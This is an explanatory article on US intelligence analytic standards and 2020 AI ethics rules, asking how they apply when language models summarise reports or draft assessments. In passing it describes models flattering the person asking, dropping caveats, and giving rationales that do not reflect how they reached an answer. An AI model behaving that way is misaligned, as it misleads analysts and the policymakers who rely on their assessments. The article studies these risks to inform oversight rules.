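# US intelligence analytic standards and AI ethics rules on analyst judgment

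## Intelligence analysis, its written rules and its use of AI

Intelligence analysis turns collected information, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from human sources, into conclusions that a government can act on. The US intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 organisations that collect and analyse intelligence, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and several bodies inside the Department of Defense, such as the National Security Agency (NSA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets policy for all of them.

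Since 2007, analysts across the US intelligence community have had to write to common standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence revised these in January 2015, almost eight years before the release of ChatGPT. Rules on artificial intelligence followed in 2020, starting with a set of ethics principles. Analysts now work under both sets of rules. When a language model has summarised the reports behind an assessment or written its first draft, the analytic standards on judgment, sourcing and uncertainty apply to text that no analyst composed, and the AI rules apply to the model, which may have influenced the analyst's conclusion.

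### Analytic products and their readers

An analytic product is a written or visual assessment that an IC agency gives to a policymaker, commander or other reader. It can be as short as a paragraph warning of a missile test or as long as a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the IC's collective view of a major question. Most are secret, but ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is public. It covers the most serious threats to the country over roughly the next year, based on information available up to 14 March 2026, and is written for policymakers, military personnel and domestic law enforcement.

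The analysts who write intelligence products usually specialise in a country, an armed force or a technical subject. Supervisors and editors review a draft before it leaves the agency, and analysts elsewhere whose subjects it touches can object. After release, ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products from across the IC and interviews senior readers, and each agency runs its own evaluation programme.

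Readers of intelligence can rarely check what they are told, because they cannot, for example, sit in on another government's deliberations. *AI and Expertise*, an article in a CIA journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can go where they cannot. They therefore depend on the intelligence product for an honest account of how good the evidence is and where the analyst has filled a gap. An analyst who lets a model read the incoming reports is also delegating, and needs the same kind of account from the model's output.

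### From the Iraq estimate to common standards

The common standards grew out of an intelligence failure over Iraq. In October 2002, before Congress voted on authorising war, the IC issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes that analysts had put together in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors searched the country and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

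In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's major key judgments, the main conclusions at the head of the paper, either overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it. Analysts had not explained their uncertainty to readers, and they had built new assessments on old ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested largely on one defector, codenamed Curveball, to whom American officers had almost no direct access.

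Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 was the larger influence on the act. Its main concern was that agencies had failed to work together, so the act created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The act's provisions on analysis relate more to the Iraq case. ODNI's *Objectivity* recounts that the act required the new office to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective and politically independent, and that it used all available sources and proper "analytic tradecraft" (sound working methods). The act also provided for detailed reviews of intelligence products and for an official to receive analysts' complaints of political pressure or bias.

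ODNI put the standards into force in 2007. Their present form, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), has five analytic standards, the last of which contains nine tradecraft standards. Several of the nine require analysts to describe the quality of sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption, and consider alternatives. These read like the Senate committee's criticisms turned into duties. The drafters had human error in mind, particularly the errors of capable people working fast with limited evidence.

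### Directives, standards, principles and frameworks

How much a document binds an analyst depends on its rank. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy System* (ICD 101, 2009) sets the hierarchy. ODNI amended it again in October 2019, according to a list kept by FAS, a Washington research group.

The Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) ranks highest. The Director of National Intelligence signs it, or the principal deputy does in the Director's absence. It gives the IC "definitive direction" and can assign duties, grant authority and set criteria for evaluation. Policy guidance ranks next and sets out the procedures for carrying out a directive. The Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) ranks below both. It contains specific rules, such as the elements of a citation, and must agree with the directives. Agencies write their own internal rules to match. The Director can also issue correspondence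 on urgent matters, which may later become a directive.

Principles and frameworks do not appear in the 2009 hierarchy. Principles are statements of norms, and the 2020 framework is largely a list of questions to work through when building, buying or using an AI system. The Intelligence Community presented both as documents to "guide personnel", which is weaker language than a directive's "shall".

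| Document | Date | Rank | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203, Analytic Standards | 2007, revised January 2015 | Directive | How analysts reason and write |
| ICD 206, Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products | 2007, revised January 2015 | Directive | How products cite and describe sources |
| Principles of AI Ethics for the IC | July 2020 | Statement of norms, outside the hierarchy | Whether and how to use AI |
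| AI Ethics Framework for the IC | June 2020, public from July | Set of questions, outside the hierarchy | Putting the principles into practice |
| ICS 206-01 | December 2024 | Standard under ICD 206 | Citing public, commercial and open-source information, including AI output |
| ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence | January 2025 | Directive | Governing AI across the IC |

The IC had no directive on AI for more than four years after the principles appeared. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the first was being prepared and would set minimum standards for all 18 agencies. The Director signed that directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. A later technical amendment reflected the new president's orders on diversity programmes.

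ICD 505 changed the standing of the 2020 principles and framework. Agencies must now apply safeguards to their AI, including "adherence to IC guidance on AI ethics", and the directive names the two documents as examples of that guidance. However, this requirement appears in a paragraph on civil liberties and privacy. An agency lawyer could argue that it makes both documents binding in full, or that it covers only their passages on rights. Under the second reading, their passages on human judgment would have about the same standing as in 2020.

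ICD 505 also requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that staff can comply with the older ICD 203 and ICD 206. That duty falls on whoever builds or buys the system. The analyst's own duties remain in the analytic directives and apply to the product whatever tool went into it. Apart from its provisions on risk management across the IC, ICD 505 does not apply to AI that anyone can use free of charge on the same terms, provided that no agency has modified it and staff use it lawfully. An analyst who takes an idea from a free public chatbot may therefore be largely outside ICD 505 and still fully subject to ICD 203.

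ODNI's directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) provides for standards to give guidance on new kinds of source that do not fit the usual citation elements. ODNI signed one such standard, ICS 206-01, on 2 December 2024. Federal News Network reported that the stated reasons for it were the growth of public and commercial data and the emergence of AI.

ICD 505 takes its restrictions on AI use and its minimum risk practices from National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and from a companion framework. President Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days. The heads of intelligence agencies were then to update their own rules to match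 and review them every year. It is unclear whether ODNI has revised ICD 505 since. The analytic directives never depended on the Biden memorandum, but according to a notice on ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, all IC policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

In the autumn of 2026 President Trump replaced the term "AI" with "super intelligence", and the State Department adopted the change in its emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In July the Intelligence Community's *AI Ethics* page listed the 2020 documents under their original titles. By late November the list was called *SI Ethics*, and it still included the companion framework to the rescinded memorandum, with "SI" in place of "AI". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has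 also led the White House's AI policy since October, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). His intelligence post gives him authority to sign IC directives on AI.

### The kinds of AI that analysts use

ICD 505 defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition covers tools that affect an analyst's work in very different ways.

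The oldest AI systems in wide use are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Developers train one on many images in which people have marked, say, aircraft or missile launchers, until it can mark such objects in new images. It usually attaches a number, the model score, to each detection. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has used such computer vision "for decades", according to its then director, Whitworth (2024). He said the agency was now training models to detect objects while analysts were asleep or looking elsewhere. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence), the purpose is to cut the time spent sifting data and to alert analysts to what deserves a look. An analyst can check a false alarm by opening the image, but a launcher that the classifier missed is harder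 to catch because nobody may ever look at that image.

Translation and search tools also process material before the analyst reads it. Speech recognition turns intercepted calls into text, and machine translation puts the text into English. Newer search systems convert each document into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then return the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the query, so a search for "fuel shortage" can find a report about empty petrol stations. These tools determine what evidence the analyst sees and how it is worded, although they don't draw conclusions about the world.

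Language models go further, because their output looks like analysis. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can condense fifty reports into a page or turn notes into a draft. It can also produce fluent sentences that its sources do not support, or drop caveats, which is harder to notice. A report may read "a source with indirect access believes", and the summary may give the belief as a fact. If analysts draw on that summary for their next product, they build one assessment on another, the same problem the Senate committee found in the Iraq estimate.

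Agents are language models that software runs in a loop with access to tools. Given a question, an agent can plan a search, read the results, search again and write an answer without a person choosing the steps. The analyst receives the finished answer and has to reconstruct from logs or citations what the agent looked at and what it passed over.

### What the CIA and other agencies have announced

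The CIA gave its fullest recent public account of these plans on 9 April 2026, when its deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke at an event in Washington. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said that the agency had had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said it would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' platforms to help draft key judgments, edit text, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to review. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the coworkers would be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

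Ellis promised that the AI coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that is hard to reconcile with the first item on his list, drafting key judgments. Key judgments are the part of a product that busy readers are most likely to read, and writing them requires an analyst to decide what the evidence shows and how firmly to say so. An analyst who edits a machine's draft may still do all of that thinking. But the draft already contains an answer, and readers can't tell from the finished page whether the analyst tested it or only edited the prose.

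The two news accounts differ on how much people were involved in the report. Semafor reported that it was written "without human involvement", while Defense One reported only that the CIA used AI to generate it. If a person chose the question, picked the sources or approved the text, the report was an AI-assisted product, meaning one with both human and machine contributions. A machine-generated product goes out without a human working on that particular item. NGA was already issuing machine-generated products by June 2025, so the CIA's report was a first only for the CIA. Whitworth told a conference that month that "no human hands" took part in a line of NGA products labeled "machine-generated GEOINT", Breaking Defense reported.

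Later statements describe faster adoption but give no newer count of AI projects. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, spoke on 30 June of "widespread adoption of AI" and of nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months. The acquisitions figure counts purchases of all kinds of technology, so it is not comparable with Ellis's 300 projects. Ratcliffe said that buying and clearing a new system had often taken three years or more, and that the goal was now to complete most acquisitions within six months. He also said that good intelligence would always need good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow". Collins (2026), in the trade-press summary *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, describes the NSA's plans for a reorganisation with a new centre for AI, due to be fully running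 in January 2027.

Practitioners disagree about whether slow adoption is the main danger. William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, writes in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without investment and policy changes the IC may find itself obsolete "before it knows it". Justin Edmondson, who works in naval intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. If he is right, the first signs would appear in how analysts reach their judgments, well before anyone could identify a wrong judgment.

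## What the analytic standards require of an analyst

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), describes what a finished assessment should contain and how the analyst should have reached it. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current text, which does not mention artificial intelligence. The directive applies to every analytic product but lets agencies adapt how they apply the standards to suit the product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. A one-paragraph warning of a missile test must meet the same standards as a National Intelligence Estimate, but it can do so more briefly. Agencies may also add standards to fit their missions.

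### The five standards

The first standard is objectivity. Analysts must work with "awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning", use techniques that reveal and reduce bias, and consider other perspectives and contrary information. They should also watch for the influence of existing analytic positions, and earlier judgments should not unduly constrain them when new developments support a different conclusion.

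Analysis must also be independent of political consideration, so nobody may shape an assessment to promote a policy or please an audience. The usual worry is that an official will pressure an analyst, but a language model can cause a similar distortion without any pressure, because models tend to agree with the person asking. An analyst who asks for evidence that sanctions are working may get a more favorable summary than one who asks whether they are working.

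Analysis must reach readers while they can still act on it, and AI most obviously helps with this. Analysis should also draw on all relevant information available, and agencies should identify important gaps and try to fill them. Machine search makes the requirement to use all available information more demanding. When only people read the reports, the available information was in practice whatever a team had time to read. Once a tool can search everything an agency holds, analysts may struggle to claim that they used all relevant information without it, but relying on it means trusting that it missed nothing important.

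The nine tradecraft standards, which make up the fifth standard, mostly concern what a reader can see on the page.

| No. | Subject | What a product should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources and methods | Identify the sources and methodologies behind its judgments and describe their quality and credibility |
| 2 | Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of events and the analyst's confidence, and explain the causes of doubt |
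| 3 | Information, assumptions and judgments | Keep the three apart and state the assumptions that matter most |
| 4 | Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible hypotheses |
| 5 | Relevance | Address what readers need to know and the implications for them |
| 6 | Argument | Put the main message first and support every judgment with evidence and coherent reasoning |
| 7 | Change | Explain how major judgments compare with earlier published ones |
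| 8 | Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments possible, including difficult ones |
| 9 | Visual information | Use graphics where they convey something better than text |

Some of these standards hardly change when a machine contributes. A map, for example, has to be clear and relevant whether a person or a machine drew it. Accuracy is more complicated because ODNI's definition includes communication, so the message a reader receives should be the one "the analyst intended to send". If a model wrote a sentence and the analyst approved it after a quick look, the analyst may not have intended anything as specific as the sentence conveys.

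### Duties of analysts, products and agency heads

The duties in ICD 203 vary in strength and in who they apply to. The objectivity standard applies to analysts and mostly uses "must", while the tradecraft standards mostly begin with "analytic products should". Agency heads "shall" ensure that their products properly apply the standards, appoint someone to deal with analysts' concerns, run an internal review programme and see that analysts receive annual training.

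"Must" and "shall" are orders, while "should" normally allows a justified exception. Within the nine tradecraft standards, every "must" that creates a duty concerns how a product words uncertainty, such as which likelihood terms it may use. A product only "should" separate evidence from assumption and assess alternatives. Read sentence by sentence, the directive is therefore stricter about a wrong probability term than about a missing alternative hypothesis. Under a general clause, however, all products "shall be consistent with" the five analytic standards, including all nine tradecraft standards. The most natural reading is that an agency may leave a recommended element out of a short item but may not release a product that presents assumptions as facts.

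This division of duties works badly when no analyst has worked on an item, as with the CIA report that Semafor described as written without human involvement. The report would still have to meet the tradecraft standards, and the head of the agency would still have to ensure that it did. But nobody would have a duty to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning. Under ICD 203, even the people who designed the system or chose its question would not have that duty unless they were analysts.

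### Separating information from assumptions and judgments

The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Judgments are conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis and assumptions. ODNI did not define "underlying intelligence information", but the contrast makes it fairly clear that the term means what the analyst had to work with before assuming or concluding anything. For example, a satellite image that shows forty lorries at a depot is information. The belief that the lorries carry fuel, because they did last year, is an assumption. The conclusion that the army is preparing to move is a judgment.

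An analytic product should state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. It should explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, it should also list indicators, which are developments that would change the judgment if detected.

An analyst receives a machine-written summary as input, so it looks like information, but the model has already selected and reworded the material and may have added conclusions. If the analyst treats the summary as information, assumptions the model introduced can enter the product unlabeled.

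The most detailed attempt to apply the standard to AI is *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), which Gerald McMahon, a senior government intelligence analyst, wrote during a fellowship at Harvard. McMahon asked what a generative tool would have to do for its user to comply with the standards on assumptions and alternatives. In his example, a surveillance team follows someone under investigation for espionage, who drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and stops at the side of the road. A tool that reports that the subject drove "evasively" has replaced three observations with an interpretation.

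McMahon wants the tool to be able to report the observations alone. If it adds that the driving may indicate counter-surveillance (an attempt to detect or shake off followers), it should mark this as an interpretation and cite a source that describes such behaviour, so that the analyst can check whether the source is reliable and fits the case. He adds that if a new report showed someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise its findings. It has to keep its assumptions consistent across a project and update them when the evidence changes.

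He sets several other conditions:

- The tool must cite original documents, so that the analyst can open them and retrace the finding.
- It must show which words come directly from a document, for instance with quotation marks.
- It must separate each judgment from the information and assumptions behind it, and identify the assumptions on which the argument hinges.
- The judgment must be plausible and fit the evidence.

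An analyst could ask for this separation in the prompt, or developers could build it into the tool. McMahon thought tools might well meet the conditions, but he only proposed an experiment. He picked these two standards partly because testing them would take only a simple tool and a sample set of documents.

A tool could meet most of these conditions in form and still mislead. A model that has to list its assumptions may leave out the one that determined which reports it selected. A citation lets the analyst confirm that a document contains a fact, but it does not reveal a second document that contradicts the first. McMahon also wants tools to follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's principles for explainable AI, one of which is that an explanation must correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Language models have particular trouble with this because they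 can write a convincing rationale that does not match how they reached the answer.

### Analysis of alternatives

ICD 203 defines analysis of alternatives as the "systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses" to explain events, explore what may happen soon and imagine possible futures. It matters most when a major judgment is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have large effects. A product that discusses an alternative should cover matters such as the alternative's assumptions, likelihood or implications for US interests. It should also identify indicators that would make the alternative more or less likely.

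McMahon argues that for a tool to support this, each alternative has to be plausible and keep information, assumptions and judgment apart. The tool also has to explain why the alternative is weaker than the main judgment, and whether the weakness is in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis. That could be hard with his own sample prompt, which asks what the subject's activity means "in the context of an espionage investigation". A drunk driver might also run stop lights and go the wrong way down a street. If the tool ranks that explanation low, the analyst needs to know whether it did so because of evidence in the reports or only because the question mentioned espionage.

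Opinions differ on whether AI will improve this part of the work. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article from May 2026, gives an optimistic view. It says that testing a conclusion against competing hypotheses has always taken a lot of time and labour, but that AI tools can now do it at scale. Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, is more worried, writing in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses and may push analysts towards the most common interpretation.

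Both could be right, since a tool can produce ten alternatives in a minute that all share the prompt's premise. Pfaff recommends using several models together with human judgment, and keeping methods such as devil's advocacy, in which someone has to argue against the prevailing view. Using several models is a weaker safeguard than it appears if they were trained on much the same text. Under ICD 203's objectivity standard, analysts themselves "must" consider alternative perspectives. An analyst who pastes in a machine's list without weighing it may fail to meet that standard, even if the page looks compliant.

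### Explaining why a judgment changed

An analytic product should state whether its major judgments match earlier published analysis, depart from it, or are the first on the topic. It should explain how "new information or different reasoning" led to those judgments and avoid boilerplate. Recurring products, such as daily crisis reports, need only note changes in judgment.

With AI, a judgment can also shift because the tool changed. Suppose a weekly product on a border dispute has called an attack unlikely for two months. The agency then replaces the model that writes the first draft, and the next draft puts the odds at roughly even, although no important new reports have come in. If the analyst accepts the draft, new information cannot explain the change, and different reasoning can explain it only if someone can state that reasoning. Writing that a different model produced the draft would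 be honest, but it would not help the reader understand the dispute. To comply, the analyst has to go back to the evidence, decide which judgment it supports and explain that decision.

Too much consistency is also a risk. A model that reads an agency's past products may repeat their conclusions, making the new product look reassuringly stable. Because human analysts can do the same, ICD 203's objectivity standard warns against letting previous judgments unduly constrain analysis.

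ODNI also wants analysts to tell readers about significant differences between agencies' judgments. If two agencies start from drafts by the same AI model, they may have fewer differences to report, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems. ICD 203 does not address this situation.

### Whether the existing wording covers AI

McMahon found two places where the directive's language is "expansive enough" to cover any technology that analysts use. One is in the first tradecraft standard, under which products should identify the "methodologies" on which their judgments rest. He thinks this could include a note on the part an AI tool played. But he cautions that AI sorts and retrieves so much of what analysts read that they may not know its role, and a statement about its use would be "uncertain at best".

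The wording partly supports him. A model that summarised the evidence for a key judgment easily counts as part of the method behind it. A classifier that chose which images the analyst saw is a harder case, and a spelling checker clearly doesn't count. But the standard gives little guidance on how to describe a method. Nearly all the quality factors it lists concern sources, such as their access, motivation and expertise, or the age of the information. It has no equivalent list for models, though a reader might want to know how often the tool makes errors on similar material or whether anyone checked its output.

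ODNI wrote the objectivity standard to address analysts' own biases, but McMahon argues that a fair reading extends it to anything else that may influence their final reasoning. The directive already names existing analytic positions as one such influence. A machine draft that contains a conclusion is close to being an existing position, even though no agency has published it.

An analyst can know that an AI draft may have influenced them without knowing how. McMahon cites studies of office workers and recruiters in which some people performed better with AI, while others relied on it too heavily and let its judgment replace their own. Pfaff argues that the influence begins earlier, by shaping how analysts frame a problem and which options seem worth considering, and she calls generative AI "a co-author of analytic reasoning". She also argues that AI cannot think, but her point about framing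 doesn't depend on that. An analyst can examine and reject a conclusion in a draft, but a question missing from the draft is much harder to notice. Edmondson reaches a related conclusion about digital platforms in general, and wants tradecraft to account for the "selection effects" built into them.

The wording therefore covers AI, at least where an analyst knows that a tool contributed. That analyst has a general duty but few instructions for carrying it out.

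### The dispute over amending ICD 203

McMahon considers the general duty insufficient and proposes adding three sentences to the objectivity standard. Analysts who use generative AI to inform their judgments would have to rely on "their own, independent judgment" when they write the assessment. They would also have to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence, and to use the tools in line with the 2020 AI Ethics Framework and their agency's policies.

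ICD 203 already expects products to contain an explanation, but a model can write one. The amendment would go further by requiring the analyst to be able to give the explanation. A supervisor could test this with a few questions. The amendment's sentence on the ethics framework would turn a set of guiding questions into something analysts "will" follow. ICD 505 has since moved partway in that direction.

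The amendment's weakest part is its requirement of "independent judgment." It allows AI to inform an analyst's judgment but includes no test for when a tool's influence has gone too far. A rule that analysts must write down a provisional view before opening the AI's draft would be easier to follow and to check. The amendment also covers only generative tools. McMahon limited it this way so that analysts would not have to account for all the data that other AI systems had processed.

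He also proposed a standing working group to study how AI affects the standards, basic AI training for all intelligence staff, and a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine a future failure and work out its causes. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use AI to assess a crisis, and another would look for ways the AI could contribute to an intelligence failure.

The case for leaving ICD 203 unchanged starts from McMahon's own concession about its wording. The standards apply to the product, so an unsupported judgment breaks them whether a person or a model wrote it. Databases and data analysis were already routine when ODNI drafted the directive, and the directive did not need a separate rule for each tool. A clause about "generative AI" could also date quickly, because it is not obvious how it would apply to an agent that searches, ranks and calculates as well as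 writes. Agencies can already adopt supplementary standards, and ODNI can put detailed rules in lower-ranking documents that are easier to revise. ODNI's choices so far fit this approach, since it put its rules for AI systems in a separate directive and dealt with the citation of AI output in a standard under ICD 206.

Critics reply that general duties leave practical questions open. The Cipher Brief article on tradecraft reform would keep the core principles but expand the standards to cover the data given to an AI system, a traceable record of prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. It acknowledges that ICD 505 includes provisions meant to close the gap, but says they need more work. Pfaff would require analysts to separate AI contributions from human ones and to describe the prompts they used. Another opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the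 System Around It*, argues for deliberately redesigning standards that were "built for human workflows". It credits Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, with raising four unresolved questions, including how analysts should distinguish AI synthesis from human judgment. If the CIA's leadership still considers that question unresolved, the current wording has not settled it in practice.

Much of this disagreement is about which document should contain the detail. ODNI could require prompt records through a lower-ranking standard without changing ICD 203. McMahon's demand for independent judgment fits better in ICD 203 itself, because it concerns what analysts personally owe their readers.

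Schlickenmaier, the former CIA analyst, wants a broader change than new wording for one directive. His September 2026 article proposes "software-defined intelligence" as a new way of thinking about the whole craft, divides it into six forms, and calls for policy changes and investment. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in July, places his earlier work among proposals to borrow flexible methods from the software industry and to deliver intelligence as a service rather than as a series of finished products. It goes further than those proposals and argues that AI allows the IC to replace the traditional production cycle.

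ICD 203 would be awkward to apply to analysis delivered as a service, because nearly all its tradecraft duties apply to products. It allows for interactive displays and requires visual analytic content to meet the other tradecraft standards. But if an ambassador questions an AI system before a meeting and receives twenty answers, ICD 203 does not specify whether each answer is a product, whether the whole conversation is one, or which earlier judgment an answer should be compared with.

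### Amendments up to December 2026

ODNI has published no amendment to ICD 203 that deals with AI. The directive has had two technical amendments since 2015. One, which McMahon dates to December 2022, changed the role of the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints. The other required agency heads to provide annual training on the standards. The US Intelligence Community's summary of the standards records a further approval in June 2023, probably of the training amendment. ODNI's archived list of directives still included ICD 203 alongside ICD 505 in July 2026.

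Congress may press for changes. An intelligence authorisation bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), S.4615, has a title on AI. One section concerns improvements to the IC's AI policies, standards and guidance, and another concerns the clear labelling of AI outputs in targeting work.

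## Human judgment in the 2020 AI ethics principles and framework

ICD 203 covers how analysts reason and write, whatever tools they use. The 2020 AI ethics principles and framework address whether and how an agency should build, buy or use an AI system, and when a person should step in.

### The drafters and their audience

Ben Huebner, then head of ODNI's civil liberties, privacy and transparency office, told a conference in March 2020 that the IC was writing its own AI principles, according to C4ISRNET's *The intelligence community is developing its own AI ethics* (2020). The Defense Department had adopted a set the month before. Federal News Network reported that Huebner said of the IC's principles, "None of them will be surprises," because the IC had worked closely with the Pentagon and largely agreed with it.

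John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, approved both documents, and ODNI published them on 23 July 2020. In ODNI's press release, *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), he said they would help guide "our mission leads and data scientists". The release credits the framework to data scientists, privacy and civil liberties officers and "other key stakeholders". Huebner also mentioned attorneys, according to FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence*. Analysts may have been among the other stakeholders, but neither list mentions them.

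The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) is intended for a wider readership. It guides staff on how to "procure, design, build, use, protect, consume, and manage AI". Analysts both use AI and consume its output, so the guide applies to them too, but it mentions them explicitly only once, in a question about which performance measures suit a system.

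The six principles take up less than a page. In short, they commit the IC to the following:

- Respect the law and act with integrity: obey the law, and follow policies that protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
- Be transparent and accountable: tell the public and intelligence readers about AI methods as far as security allows, and identify who is responsible for AI and its outcomes.
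- Be objective and equitable: take active steps to find and reduce bias.
- Keep development and use human-centred: temper a machine's guidance with human judgment, especially where an action could affect people's rights.
- Be secure and resilient: make AI reliable and accurate, and limit an adversary's chances of influencing it.
- Draw on science and technology: work with researchers and use good practice from inside and outside government.

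### What "tempering" a machine's guidance means

The human-centred principle refers to "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment". To temper something is to moderate it, so the wording implies that the machine offers guidance first and a person then adjusts it. It doesn't specify how much adjustment is enough. An analyst could claim to have tempered a machine's draft after changing one word or rewriting most of it.

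The principle emphasizes human judgment most for actions that could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. If a classifier matches a traveller's face to a suspect's photograph and officers are about to detain the traveller, a wrong match would harm a particular person, and the principle clearly calls for human judgment before anyone acts. If a model's summary leads an analyst to write, wrongly, that a foreign army is not preparing to attack, thousands of people could die. But the assessment itself takes away nobody's constitutional rights, so only the principle's general wording about tempering technological guidance with human judgment would apply.

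Errors in assessments fit better under the principles on objectivity and accuracy. Huebner clearly had them in mind. He told reporters that if a cabinet member asks a briefer "How do we know that?", the briefer can never reply that "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us", Federal News Network reported. The framework includes a similar question, but under transparency rather than human judgment.

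According to the Intelligence Community, the principles set out "general norms" that agencies should follow when they apply existing law and policy, and do not supersede either. An assessment about the foreign army therefore still has to meet ICD 203, regardless of how an agency interprets the human-centred principle.

### The questions on human judgment and accountability

The framework opens its section on human judgment and accountability by stating that assessed risk will determine when and how much a human takes part, but it provides no scale for assessing that risk. The section then lists thirteen questions in seven groups.

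An agency first has to decide at what points, "if any", the decision process needs a human. It may therefore leave people out altogether, which makes sense for a tool that sorts parking permit requests. But where AI could have "significant consequences", the agency must work out how it will ensure that an individual takes part and is accountable. The only examples of such consequences in the text are loss of rights and interference with civil liberties. A manager could reasonably put a warning of war in the same class, although the text does not require it.

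The AI Ethics Framework suggests two points at which a person could step in: before the results go into analysis, and before the outputs go on to other uses. The choice makes a large difference to an analyst. Someone who checks a machine's summary before reading further can discard it while the question is still open. If the first check comes when the paper is ready to leave the agency, the summary may already have shaped the main judgment, and the reviewer will see only the finished argument.

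The "accountable human" is the person whom an agency designates to answer for an AI system or its use. There can be more than one. The framework does not specify whether this should be the analyst, the analyst's supervisor or the manager of the tool. Agencies have to determine what qualifications the role requires and whether the people in it know that they hold it, since in a large agency a name can stay on an approval form long after the person has changed jobs. They also have to decide how accountability passes from one person to another. Intelligence officers often move between posts, and a crisis team may hand over every twelve hours, so a single AI-assisted product could have several accountable humans before it reaches a reader.

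The framework's section on stewardship asks who is "ultimately responsible for the decisions of the AI", who maintains the system, and who receives complaints about it, and whether that last person has the authority to limit or stop its use. An agency could give all these roles to one official or divide them among several. If it divides them, an analyst who spots a fault in the tool may be accountable for the paper without having the authority to limit or stop the tool's use.

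The person accountable for an AI system has to be able to tell good output from bad, so the framework includes one question on what that person needs to know to judge the system's reliability and accuracy, and another on access controls and training. Huebner gave the example of a speech recognition tool trained mostly on one region's dialect. It would transcribe another region's dialect of the same language much less accurately, and the user would need to know that. An analyst using a language model might need to know how often it drops caveats from reports like the ones at hand, and whether the agency has changed the model since anyone last tested it.

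The section also says agencies should consider how introducing an accountable human might produce cognitive biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A reviewer who expects an invasion may accept every detection of a tank column and send back every report of a withdrawal for further checks. The result may be less balanced than the machine's original output. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and defer to the machine when it reports high confidence. The section does not name that bias, though the general term "cognitive biases" covers it, and it recommends no remedy for either.

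Finally, an agency has to know who will handle unresolved disputes about the AI or its outputs. For example, an analyst may think a model's interpretation of a set of intercepts is wrong, while the data scientist who built the model disagrees. If the dispute is about the tool's performance, the agency's AI staff seem the natural people to handle it. If a supervisor insists on keeping the model's conclusion in a paper, the analyst may instead have a complaint under ICD 203.

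### Bias, objectivity and a misquoted directive

The framework's section on bias deals more directly with the quality of assessments. It acknowledges that the IC deliberately builds some bias into its tools, for example by designing models to screen out irrelevant information and focus on particular foreign targets. It calls on agencies to reduce "undesired bias", which includes any bias that could undermine "analytic validity and reliability" or harm individuals.

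Wanted and unwanted bias can be hard to tell apart, because deciding what is irrelevant is often part of the analysis. A model set up to find reports of troop movements may discard a report that a military hospital has cancelled its doctors' leave. An experienced analyst might have recognised the cancelled leave as a sign of war.

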